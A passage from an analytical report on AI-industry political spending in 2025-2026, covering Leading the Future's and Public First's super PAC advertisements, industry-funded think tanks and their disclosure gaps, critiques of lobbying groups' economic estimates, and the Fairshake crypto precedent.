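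Text messages are easier to trace when a super PAC sends them. Citation Needed's spending tracker, *Tech Influence Watch*, shows that on 2 July 2026 American Mission, Leading the Future's super PAC for Republican races, reported spending $252,901 to support Kevin Hern's Senate campaign in Oklahoma. A single entry covers both advertising space and texts, so outsiders can't tell how much was spent on each.

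By August, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was turning to data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group would advertise in favour of them in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and that it was starting another super PAC, Building the Future. Data centres had become an election issue. According to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), candidates and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements mentioning them.

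### Two ways to attack Alex Bores

Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democratic races, spent nearly $120,000 airing the December advertisement against Bores. In it, the group told Manhattan Democrats that the RAISE Act would "fail to keep people safe", asked whether Bankman-Fried should be "shaping AI safety for our kids", and concluded that America needed "one smart national policy". The group thus accepted that government should make AI safe, and disputed only whether the states or the federal government should do it.

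This was sensible positioning, since 80% of American adults in a Gallup survey from September 2025 wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The script described the RAISE Act less well, because the bill dealt with catastrophic harm from the largest developers' models, not with children's use of AI. Think Big also released the advertisement within days of Governor Hochul's proposal to replace Bores's text with California's, which would have removed most of the inconsistency between the two states.

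Within about two months the group had changed the subject. In January 2026 Think Big spent $326,000 on an advertisement about Bores's former employer, Palantir. Palantir is a data analysis company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) quotes the advertisement's claim that Bores earned hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the claim false and defamatory.

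Bores worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, while it held an ICE contract. He says he never worked on that contract, kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he did work on, and left because of ICE. City & State notes that the controversy over ICE began well before he left. The record supports criticism of how long he stayed, but not the charge that he built the technology. A later Think Big advertisement, quoted in NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, said instead that "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE". That claim is vaguer and harder to disprove, though he had left the company years earlier.

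Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is among Leading the Future's donors. Vlasto's defence was that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican super PAC, and not to Think Big. The money did go to American Mission, but the same people run both groups.

By June, the race was saturated with advertising. Fortune (2026) counted five commercials in one break during a televised debate, three of them about Bores. The first, from Think Big, called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, and the other two supported him.

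### Chris Gober and the missing subject

American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober came out alongside the first one against Bores. Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Musk's super PAC, was running in the Republican primary for an open House seat in Texas. The script called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". It never mentioned AI, and the closest line was about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it, according to The Texas Tribune, and paid for nearly half of the advertising on Gober's behalf in the primary.

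Voters could not learn from the ad about Gober that its funders wanted lighter AI rules, or what Gober thought about those rules. In Utah, Think Big recommended the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". Koltai (2026) compares the two in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns.

Part of the explanation is that candidates' supporters talk about what wins votes. Axios' *Trump dominates Republican midterm ads for House, Senate* (2026) found that the vast majority of Republican advertisements up to February were about Trump. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* shows that in House races up to August, 40% of pro-Republican ad airings mentioned immigration and 36% of pro-Democratic ones mentioned the cost of living. Groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency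 and the environment have also long campaigned on popular subjects other than their own.

Leading the Future also doesn't need to persuade voters about AI. Hunt told NBC News that it chooses candidates by questionnaire and public record, so it knows their views before it spends. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described the strategy to The Texas Tribune as electing "kindred spirits". Politicians are also an audience for the ads, and they can look up who paid. The independent researcher Molly White told Michigan Public that the super PACs are mainly sending a message to other candidates, and for that purpose winning a race on immigration works as well as winning one on AI.

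The silence has a price, though. If Gober's voters never heard about AI, the group cannot claim that they endorsed its policy.

### The safety side's advertisements

Public First's super PACs did much the same. In North Carolina, the network spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, with an advertisement about immigration raids and holding Trump accountable. The advertisement did not mention the ongoing dispute over a new data centre in her district. In Utah, the network spent more than $950,000 to support the Republican Celeste Maloy, and an AI-funded advertisement for her quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the industry, has collected more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded groups of both kinds, and its researchers told Jenkins that most do not discuss AI. Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs*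 (2026) acknowledges that the collection is incomplete because nobody can capture every online advertisement.

Carson explained to NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". He had told NOTUS that his side had 85% of public opinion behind it. If even the side with the popular position mostly avoids the subject, fear of voters who distrust AI cannot be the whole reason Leading the Future stays silent about it. Both networks seem to have concluded that few people base their vote for Congress on AI.

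Bores's race and a few issue campaigns were exceptions. Kang's *Anthropic-backed super PAC Public First Action begins running ads urging AI regulations* describes one such issue campaign in New Jersey. In Manhattan, the Anthropic-backed network ran an advertisement praising Bores as the author of the RAISE Act, which it presented as a way to get "real safeguards" and make large technology companies answer for their conduct. The advertisement at least told voters what the donors wanted, though by then Hochul had removed the Act's ban on risky releases.

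Other pro-Bores advertising was no more candid than Think Big's. Jobs and Democracy PAC attacked "right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids" without mentioning that Anthropic, an AI company worth $380 billion, was funding the network behind the ad. Public First Action also says it is fighting "Big Tech". Adam Green, a board member of Guardrails Alliance's sister nonprofit, told Wimbish that Anthropic "doesn't have clean hands" to deliver that message.

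Vague advertising also makes it easier to back candidates who disagree with the donors. Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI laws without adequate safeguards. Its Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer in Texas, who told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and looked forward to enacting Trump's AI framework, which would override state laws. In Florida, both networks supported Byron Donalds for governor. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, and Public First ran advertisements praising him for apparently opposing federal preemption.

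## Think tanks, scholars and advocacy groups with industry funding

Legislators who oppose a safety bill need reasons to cite, and think tanks, trade groups and professors can supply more of them than a thirty-second advertisement. A company gives money to one of them, the recipient publishes a study or an op-ed, and a legislator quotes it in a letter or invites its author to testify. The company's funding may go unmentioned. None of this is improper, and the company need not ask for anything in return, because it can fund people who already agree with it.

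Disclosure rules do little to reveal who funds a think tank's work. Witnesses before a House committee must declare federal grants and foreign government payments related to the hearing's subject, but not a company's gifts to their employer. Think tanks mostly decide for themselves what to disclose about their donors. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, found that 18 of the top 50 American think tanks reveal no donors and only nine are fully transparent. The brief tracked money from governments and military contractors, so its scores are a rough guide to how openly think tanks disclose technology money.

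Some organizations disclose more about their donors. Brookings (2026) does not let corporate donors stay anonymous, and reports that Google's charitable arm and Amazon each gave between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025. Its 2024 analysis of SB 1047 corrected several claims by the bill's opponents, even though Google was one of them.

### Five funded groups

American Edge comes closest to being one company's creation. Meta gave it $38 million in its first two fiscal years, nearly all its income, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, argued that Meta may have founded the group, because its first year's revenue was a single $4 million gift, Competition Policy International reported. The tax figures in Grantable's *American Edge* add up to about $168 million in revenue by October 2025.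 The donors of the other $130 million are not public.

Little of that money goes to other groups. American Edge spent $28.2 million in its 2025 fiscal year, including $160,000 on 14 grants. Most were about $10,000 and went to groups such as the Latino Coalition and the Hispanic Heritage Foundation. In fiscal 2023 it gave $32,500 to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, according to Cause IQ's *American Edge*. The 2025 grants were for general support, so the filings don't link any of them to a position on AI.

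Between February and June 2024, the group spent $150,000 to $190,000 on Facebook advertisements against AI regulation, which at least six million people saw. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, also turned a study into an op-ed for Florida Politics, warning that merger limits and European-style rules could drive investors away from the state's start-ups. Kelly told Transformer that the group was informing people about China's plan to supplant the United States in technology.

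The Chamber of Progress is a trade group with many funders. Adam Kovacevich, who had led a policy team at Google, launched it in 2021 as a centre-left coalition, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). Its members include Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Apple and Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), the group says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. That would prevent any one member from blocking a position, but a dissatisfied member can still leave and stop funding the group.

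Trade groups also collect and circulate scholars' work. The Chamber of Progress quoted researchers from the Foundation for American Innovation, the American Enterprise Institute and George Mason University's Mercatus Center on its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Dean Ball of Mercatus compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. The page listed the scholars' employers but not those employers' funders.

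NetChoice represents large internet companies and publishes its list of members, so legislators can easily find out whom it speaks for. It asked Virginia's governor to veto a broad AI bill, according to NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the governor vetoed it. NetChoice also urged the Senate to pass the 2025 moratorium. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked a federal court to grant a motion by Google in a lawsuit over the chatbot company Character.AI.

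The R Street Institute is harder to classify. Its largest recorded funder is the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which gave $7.1 million of the $28.3 million in grants that Grantable's *R Street Institute* found for 2018 to 2025. The Consumer Technology Association gave $18,743 in 2024. These records cover only grants from other nonprofits, so they do not show how much Google and Amazon give directly. R Street's revenue was $13.4 million in 2022, according to ProPublica.

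Technology money probably did not create R Street's views on AI. According to R Street Institute's *About R Street*, former staff of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded it in 2012 to promote "limited, effective government". Adam Thierer, who proposed the moratorium, published a book in favour of "permissionless innovation" in 2014. But donors can still decide which long-held views to support by funding salaries and research staff.

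Thierer presented his proposal at a House hearing on 21 May 2025, the day before the House passed the moratorium. He testified that American developers risked being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect". The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) also added letters making the opposing case from Encode, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media to the hearing record. An article on the New York State Senate's website, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, objected that Thierer and a co-author, Frazier, had not estimated what state regulation would cost.

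The Abundance Institute is the least transparent of the five. In March 2025 two of its staff, Chilson and Smith (2025), asked the White House for preemption, citing an Andreessen Horowitz paper in support. Less than three weeks later Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that overregulation was the biggest threat to competition in AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* calls the institute "tech-backed" but gives no sums, and the institute does not name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell which companies fund it.

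When groups like these act together, they can look more independent of one another than they are. In August 2024, R Street, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and five others told Newsom that they came "from across the ideological spectrum". Their politics did vary, but at least three of the eight took money from technology companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, apparently for the 2025 moratorium, names Andreessen Horowitz, Google and Meta alongside the Abundance Institute and the Cato Institute without showing who funds whom.

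### Fei-Fei Li's op-ed

The best-known case of a missing disclosure concerns Fei-Fei Li. On 6 August Li (2024) argued in *Fortune* that SB 1047 would penalise developers, devastate open-source work and cut universities off from the models they study. *Fortune*'s author note described her as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'", but did not mention that she had founded World Labs, a start-up valued at more than $1 billion. Its backer Andreessen Horowitz was campaigning against the bill. The connection was already public, as the *Financial Times* had reported on the company and its investors in July.

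The next day, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted the op-ed in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which identified Li by her Stanford post. The eight House Democrats and Nancy Pelosi then cited her and, according to reporting quoted by Astral Codex Ten, did not mention Andreessen Horowitz either. On 27 August, the eight groups quoted the House members in their letter to Newsom, which the R Street Institute published.

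Li does not seem to have publicly answered the criticism about disclosure. The replies in 2024 mostly addressed her argument. Bengio (2024) agreed with her that federal rules would be preferable but pointed out that Congress was gridlocked. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thought she had misread the liability rules. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, so her warning about universities depended on companies withdrawing their open models. That worry was reasonable, and disclosing her investors would not have made it less so.

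The expert group she helped lead in 2025 recommended several of the safeguards in SB 1047, which is evidence that she was not simply speaking for Andreessen Horowitz.

The bill's supporters had a similar problem. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, held shares in a company that tests AI systems for safety, and critics said the company would profit from the bill's audits. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave up about $20 million in equity in response. Few people could afford to do that, whereas disclosing a financial interest is free.

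### Universities as coalition members

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023, and its members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, according to Field's report on the group's advertisements against the RAISE Act. The group told New York legislators that it represented "the open source AI community". Carnegie Mellon is also on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework and the SANDBOX Act*, along with Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. The SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

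A university's membership in a coalition is weak evidence of what its faculty think, because administrators usually decide which coalitions to join. Universities are also less disinterested than they may appear, since their researchers need open models to study, and many of them want computing power or grants from the companies that would have to comply with the law.

### How CCIA reached $600 billion

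CCIA, the trade association behind the $600 billion estimate, lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In May 2025, six months before that estimate, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the gain from preemption at up to $269 billion. The calculations for the two figures are in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) and *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025).

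| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption thanks to preemption | 20% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Forecast of AI's effect on the economy | Goldman Sachs: growth 0.4 points higher each year | Penn Wharton: GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Share of that effect credited to preemption | All of it | All of it |
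| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The contract savings are the smaller part. Wagener multiplies a 15% productivity gain by 20% more adoption to get 3%, then applies that to $1.3 trillion of spending on professional services. The 3% figure is correct only if the share of contractors' workers using AI rises by 20 percentage points. If the share instead rose by a fifth, say from 40% to 48%, the gain would be 1.2% and the saving about $16 billion. He also assumes that contractors pass the whole saving on to the government.

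The tax revenue estimate has a much bigger problem, because it credits preemption with all of AI's projected contribution to GDP. Wagener takes Penn Wharton's forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $659 billion that year, and multiplies it by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects. That gives $114 billion for 2035 and $561 billion over the decade. But Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, not of preemption, and published in September 2025, when states were already passing AI laws and no federal law overrode them. Preemption could account for the whole amount only if AI would otherwise add nothing to the economy for ten years, and Wagener himself says only that adoption "would likely slow significantly".

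Preemption would bring in about $56 billion if state laws would otherwise reduce the AI gain by a tenth, but less than $6 billion if they would reduce it by a hundredth. CCIA has no evidence on which figure is closer to the truth. The calculation does not use the 1,134 state bills listed in a table or count any benefits of the laws. The total more than doubled between May and November because Wagener switched to another economic forecast.

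Publications still repeated the number. S&P Global (2025) wrote on 2 December that a ten-year pause "would save the federal government $600 billion", crediting CCIA without saying whom it represents. CFO Dive did name CCIA's large members.

### How an assumption became a projection

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a rival estimate the same month. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), of its technology centre, wrote that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030 under rules like Colorado's. They based this on a 1% fall in productivity, which they said the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, "projects" from the state's law.

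The Common Sense Institute (2025) took the 1% from a James Madison Institute study of Florida, which it described as resting "solely on an empirical assumption", and showed what the same assumption would imply for Colorado. The James Madison Institute was also open about this, writing "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient". The Chamber presented the Colorado illustration as a forecast for the whole country, which the Common Sense Institute had not made.

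Crenshaw and Richards also cite the Common Sense Institute's estimate that 40,000 jobs would be lost under Colorado's law on discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and lending. The institute assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, partly because it had so little data. None of these numbers measures the cost of a frontier-AI law.

### The safety side's grants, fellowships and reporters

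Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. It gave the Center for AI Safety about $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023, before the center's advocacy arm sponsored SB 1047. Cause IQ puts the revenue of the related Open Philanthropy Action Fund at $50.1 million, well above American Edge's $31.9 million in 2023, though the fund also works on causes other than AI.

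Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, which then helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 1047 later adopted.

Funders can also reach legislators by paying for fellowships. In October 2023, Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow who drafts a senator's questions for a hearing can have more influence than a witness, and nobody watching will know who pays the fellow. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had also helped fund six AI fellows in Congress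 through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has also taken Open Philanthropy money, pays for reporters in established newsrooms. It promises that funders have no say over coverage, but this promise has the same weakness as the Chamber of Progress's similar one. Tarbell now publishes Transformer, the outlet that examined American Edge's advertising. Tarbell's funding matters little to that examination because anyone can check Transformer's figures against Meta's ad library and the tax returns.

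Unlike American Edge's donors, Coefficient Giving publishes most of its grants. It also has less to gain financially, since a stricter law would not raise its income, although Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic complicates that. But people can distort evidence to support a conviction as easily as a business interest, and a researcher whose whole field depends on one foundation for money has a reason to avoid concluding that the risks are small.

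### Does funding change conclusions?

The best evidence on industry funding and research results comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard measures of study quality did not explain these differences.

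The effect was far larger in tobacco research. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. It found that 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Reviewers have more freedom than people running a trial because they choose which studies to count and how to weigh them. Think-tank writers have at least as much freedom when they write about AI bills.

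Neither study could assign funding at random, so companies may partly have picked researchers who already agreed with them. Either way, the funded papers give legislators an unrepresentative sample of what experts think.

Research on industry funding in AI has mostly measured how widespread it is. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that large technology companies had funded more than half of the faculty whose funding could be traced at four leading universities. It did not test whether those academics reached different conclusions from colleagues without such funding. Nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of industry-funded and independent work on AI legislation, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking.

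An argument can be right even if industry funded it. SB 1047 used the "average market price" of cloud computing to define the models it covered. R Street and its allies told Newsom that nobody could reliably calculate this price because large customers negotiate private discounts. Someone who sells cloud computing could confirm or refute that without knowing who funds R Street. Wagener's estimate fails because of a step visible in his own table, and it would fail even if a university had published it.

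An expert's funding matters more when readers have to take the expert's word for something. Few legislators could judge for themselves whether SB 1047 would "devastate the open-source community", as Li predicted, so they relied on her reputation. Her investors were relevant to how much they should have relied on it.

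## How an industry super PAC works, from Fairshake to Leading the Future

Companies use super PACs to influence legislators' chances of re-election, whereas they fund research to change what legislators think of a bill. The cryptocurrency industry developed this approach for the 2024 elections with a super PAC called Fairshake, and Leading the Future's founders openly copied it a year later.

### What Fairshake did in 2024

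Fairshake launched in late 2023. Citation Needed's *FairShake* lists its main donors as Coinbase (a cryptocurrency exchange), Ripple (a payments company) and Andreessen Horowitz. News that the network had more than $85 million to spend became public on 31 January 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Candidates therefore knew about the money before the first congressional primaries, when Fairshake had spent little of it.

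The fund kept growing. Public Citizen counted $50.5 million from Coinbase alone over the 2024 cycle, nearly all of it for Fairshake and its two affiliates. White (2026) puts the industry's spending in that cycle at $130 million. The higher figure in Newsio's *Crypto’s $245 million campaign finance operation filled airwaves with ads* (2024) probably includes money the groups had raised but not yet spent.

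Fairshake supports Republicans through one arm, Defend American Jobs, and Democrats through another, Protect Progress. This lets the same donors take part in both parties' primaries under names that suit each set of voters, and gives them allies whoever wins control of Congress. In the autumn of 2024, Defend American Jobs was trying to unseat a Democratic senator in Ohio, while Protect Progress had spent $20 million on Democrats in other Senate races, including Ruben Gallego in Arizona (The Washington Times, 2024).

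Most candidates the network helped were already likely to win. It spent nearly $2 million supporting Steven Horsford, a Nevada congressman who had voted for major crypto bills. The advertisements praised him for bringing union jobs to the state and capping the price of insulin, and did not mention crypto.

The network targeted a few opponents as a warning to others. In the primary for California's open Senate seat, it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat allied with the crypto critic Elizabeth Warren. Fortune (2024) reported that Porter blamed an "onslaught of billionaires" for her March 2024 defeat, and that a crypto super PAC's spokesperson thanked her for the credit.

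The biggest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and could hold up crypto bills there. According to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, Defend American Jobs spent $40.13 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Its ads presented Moreno as supporting Trump's economic and border policies and mentioned neither crypto nor Brown.

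A former Coinbase employee quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) said Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto: "It's about hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection."

### How much Fairshake's money decided

After Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". It claimed a 91% win rate in the 2024 elections. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

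The win rate is poor evidence of influence, because a group can achieve a high one by picking safe candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, examined the 39 candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Before the vote, 27 of them had at least a 90% chance of winning and another five had at least 75%. Even using the lowest odds in each band and counting the other seven as losses, the expected number of wins without any help is 28. At realistic odds it is well above 30. Stand With Crypto's list differs from Fairshake's, but the two groups had similar aims and shared a major backer.

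The Fairshake network told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

The claims about Porter and Brown are also doubtful. Porter won about 15% of the vote, less than half of what Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey each received, and Schiff had been ahead of her in money and polls. Ten million dollars of hostile advertising must have hurt her, but it probably did not keep her out of the final round. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven. The $40 million may have decided a race that close, but many other factors may have too.

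Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026, and crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him, more than the industry had ever spent on one race. He won on what Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, describes as a sweeping night for Democrats across the country. The comparison with his earlier race is imperfect because the opponent was different, but the result still followed the national mood even though crypto groups spent more against him in the same state.

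Fairshake has a better claim to have decided smaller races. Semafor judged it pivotal in close House contests in Arizona, Texas and Washington, where it spent earlier than AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, and far more. In several other races both groups spent more than $1 million, and neither can claim the result alone. Advertising can also count for more in primaries, because few people vote in them and those who do can't choose by party. In 2026 crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners.

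Congress then gave the industry much of what it wanted. In May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat, the House passed FIT21, a bill to set lighter rules for crypto markets. Boorghani's *Fairshake* reports that 71 Democrats voted for it. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Fairshake had allies on the committees that drafted the act.

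The money may have worked, but there are other explanations for this sequence of events. Some Democrats had voted for FIT21 in committee in July 2023, before Fairshake launched. Trump had promised to support crypto, and his party won both chambers. Even if Brown had kept his seat, Republicans would still have had a Senate majority and taken the Banking Committee chair from him. White overstates the industry's influence when he writes that its 2024 spending "bought them Trump", since Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race.

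The industry's money also had limited influence once senators disagreed among themselves. In September 2026 the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, the industry's main bill to regulate digital assets, even though crypto super PACs had about $260 million for the coming elections.

### How one attack can move many votes

A super PAC cannot afford to attack every legislator who votes against its donors' interests, but it doesn't need to if attacking one frightens the rest. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this might work.

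Suppose 300 members of Congress favour an AI safety bill, and each would vote for it if doing so lowered her chance of re-election by no more than one percentage point. An industry fund has $100 million. A serious attack costs it $10 million and cuts the target's chance of re-election by 20 points. At first each member thinks there is a 2% chance that the fund will attack her over this vote. Her expected loss is 2% of 20 points, or 0.4 points, so she votes for the bill.

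The fund then spends $10 million against one member, and she loses. The other 299 now know that the fund will spend its money, and over which issue. If each raises her estimated chance of being the next target to 10%, her expected loss rises to 2 points and she votes no. The fund has then changed 299 votes for about $33,000 each, while attacking all 299 members would have cost nearly $3 billion.

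The members would be fairly safe if they stuck together. The fund has $90 million left, enough for nine attacks. If all 299 vote for the bill, each has a 3% chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 0.6 points, which she would accept. But if only 45 do, each of them has a 20% chance and an expected loss of 4 points. A member therefore has to guess how many others will give in. A large fund announced early makes her expect more of them to give in, and so does a high win rate, even a padded one.

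An attack backfires when it brings the target enough money and attention to offset the damage. Suppose donors who support the bill respond with $15 million in spending on her behalf, and news coverage of the attack makes her better known. The table shows what the other members might conclude.

| Invented case | Chance of being next | Effect of an attack on re-election | Expected effect | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
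| No attack yet | 2% | −20 points | −0.4 points | For |
| Target gets no help and loses | 10% | −20 points | −2 points | Against |
| Help offsets most of the damage | 10% | −5 points | −0.5 points | For |
| Help outweighs the damage | 10% | +5 points | +0.5 points | For |

In the third case, the fund has spent $10 million and changed no votes. In the fourth, an ambitious member might even hope to be attacked. This can happen even if the target loses. It depends on whether other members expect the same help if they are attacked, so helping one target would not reassure them if donors could not afford to do it again.

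Whether the fund caused a defeat also matters little, as long as other members believe it did. Fairshake had good reason to claim credit for Brown's loss within hours, whatever had decided the race. By the same logic, when Brown returned, the network lost leverage as well as the money it had spent trying to stop him. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from fear, and that lawmakers now have much less to fear.

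The real quantities are unknown. Nobody has measured how likely members of Congress think an attack is, and few would admit that a super PAC had changed their vote. The example also ignores everything else a vote can bring a member, such as donations from the other side.

### The founding of Leading the Future

Leading the Future announced its $100 million effort on 25 August 2025. In a press release quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025), the group promised to support "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI".

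Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt run Leading the Future. Vlasto had been a spokesperson for Fairshake and remained connected to it after the new group launched. Before that, he was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt runs Targeted Victory, a Republican digital campaign firm. Sludge (2025) noted that the new group planned to combine federal and state super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits, as Fairshake had, for "maximum flexibility".

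Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists the largest gifts and their dates, and NOTUS (2026) gives the recipients of the two smaller ones.

| Donor | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Half on 22 August 2025, half on 11 February 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Same dates |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
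| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | $500,000, to Think Big | 21 October 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, the company of Joe Lonsdale | $250,000, to American Mission | Second half of 2025 |

Four people gave $75 million of the roughly $76 million that the network's super PACs raised. When the founders announced a $100 million fund, the super PAC had received only $25 million from its largest donors. The rest was pledges or undisclosed money.

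There was still a gap at the end of 2025 between the $125 million that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised and the roughly $51 million in the super PACs' filings. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, or to state committees, which do not report to the FEC. Some had probably been pledged but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz gave a second $25 million in February, but Brockman told OpenAI staff around the start of October 2026 that he had no plans to do the same.

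For deterrence, a promised $100 million works as well as a real one until legislators find out how much of it exists.

### How Leading the Future picks its races

Donors mostly give to the main super PAC, which passes the money to Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Each received $5 million in 2025 and again in the first three months of 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* also lists $3 million for American Mission Florida, a committee for that state's elections. Building the Future, the pro-data-centre super PAC, began advertising only in mid-October.

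By the end of January 2026, the network had entered two congressional races, supporting Chris Gober in Texas and opposing Alex Bores in New York, but it later spent in 50. Its spending totals $37.6 million, according to Citation Needed, with half supporting Republicans and 28% supporting Democrats.

The remaining 22%, about $8.2 million, all went to attacks on Bores. Fairshake spent nearly a third of its 2026 money on attacks but spread them over several candidates. Bores was a logical choice to make an example of because he had written a frontier-AI bill and was running for Congress. Defeating him would warn both state legislators considering similar bills and members of Congress.

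The group spent most of the other large sums on candidates it had little reason to fear. It spent about $1 million each on Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, Democratic congressmen from safe New York districts. It also spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, former members of Congress from Illinois who were seeking to return. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, notes that Think Big praised both for voting for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law.

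Such support is useful even when the candidate would have won anyway, because new members remember who helped them and incumbents in safe seats may later chair committees. Spending on a primary in a safe district can also decide who holds the seat for years, since the dominant party's nominee usually wins the general election.

Moffatt and Vlasto say they judge candidates by their commitment to "advancing a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities. NOTUS calls the phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Stan (2026) adds in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the donors want to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules.

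NOTUS's reading is plausible but slightly too simple, since a national framework could include strict federal duties. The published test does not specify what the framework would require of developers, so a candidate could meet it by supporting mandatory outside audits or no duties at all. Voters have no way to tell which the group prefers.

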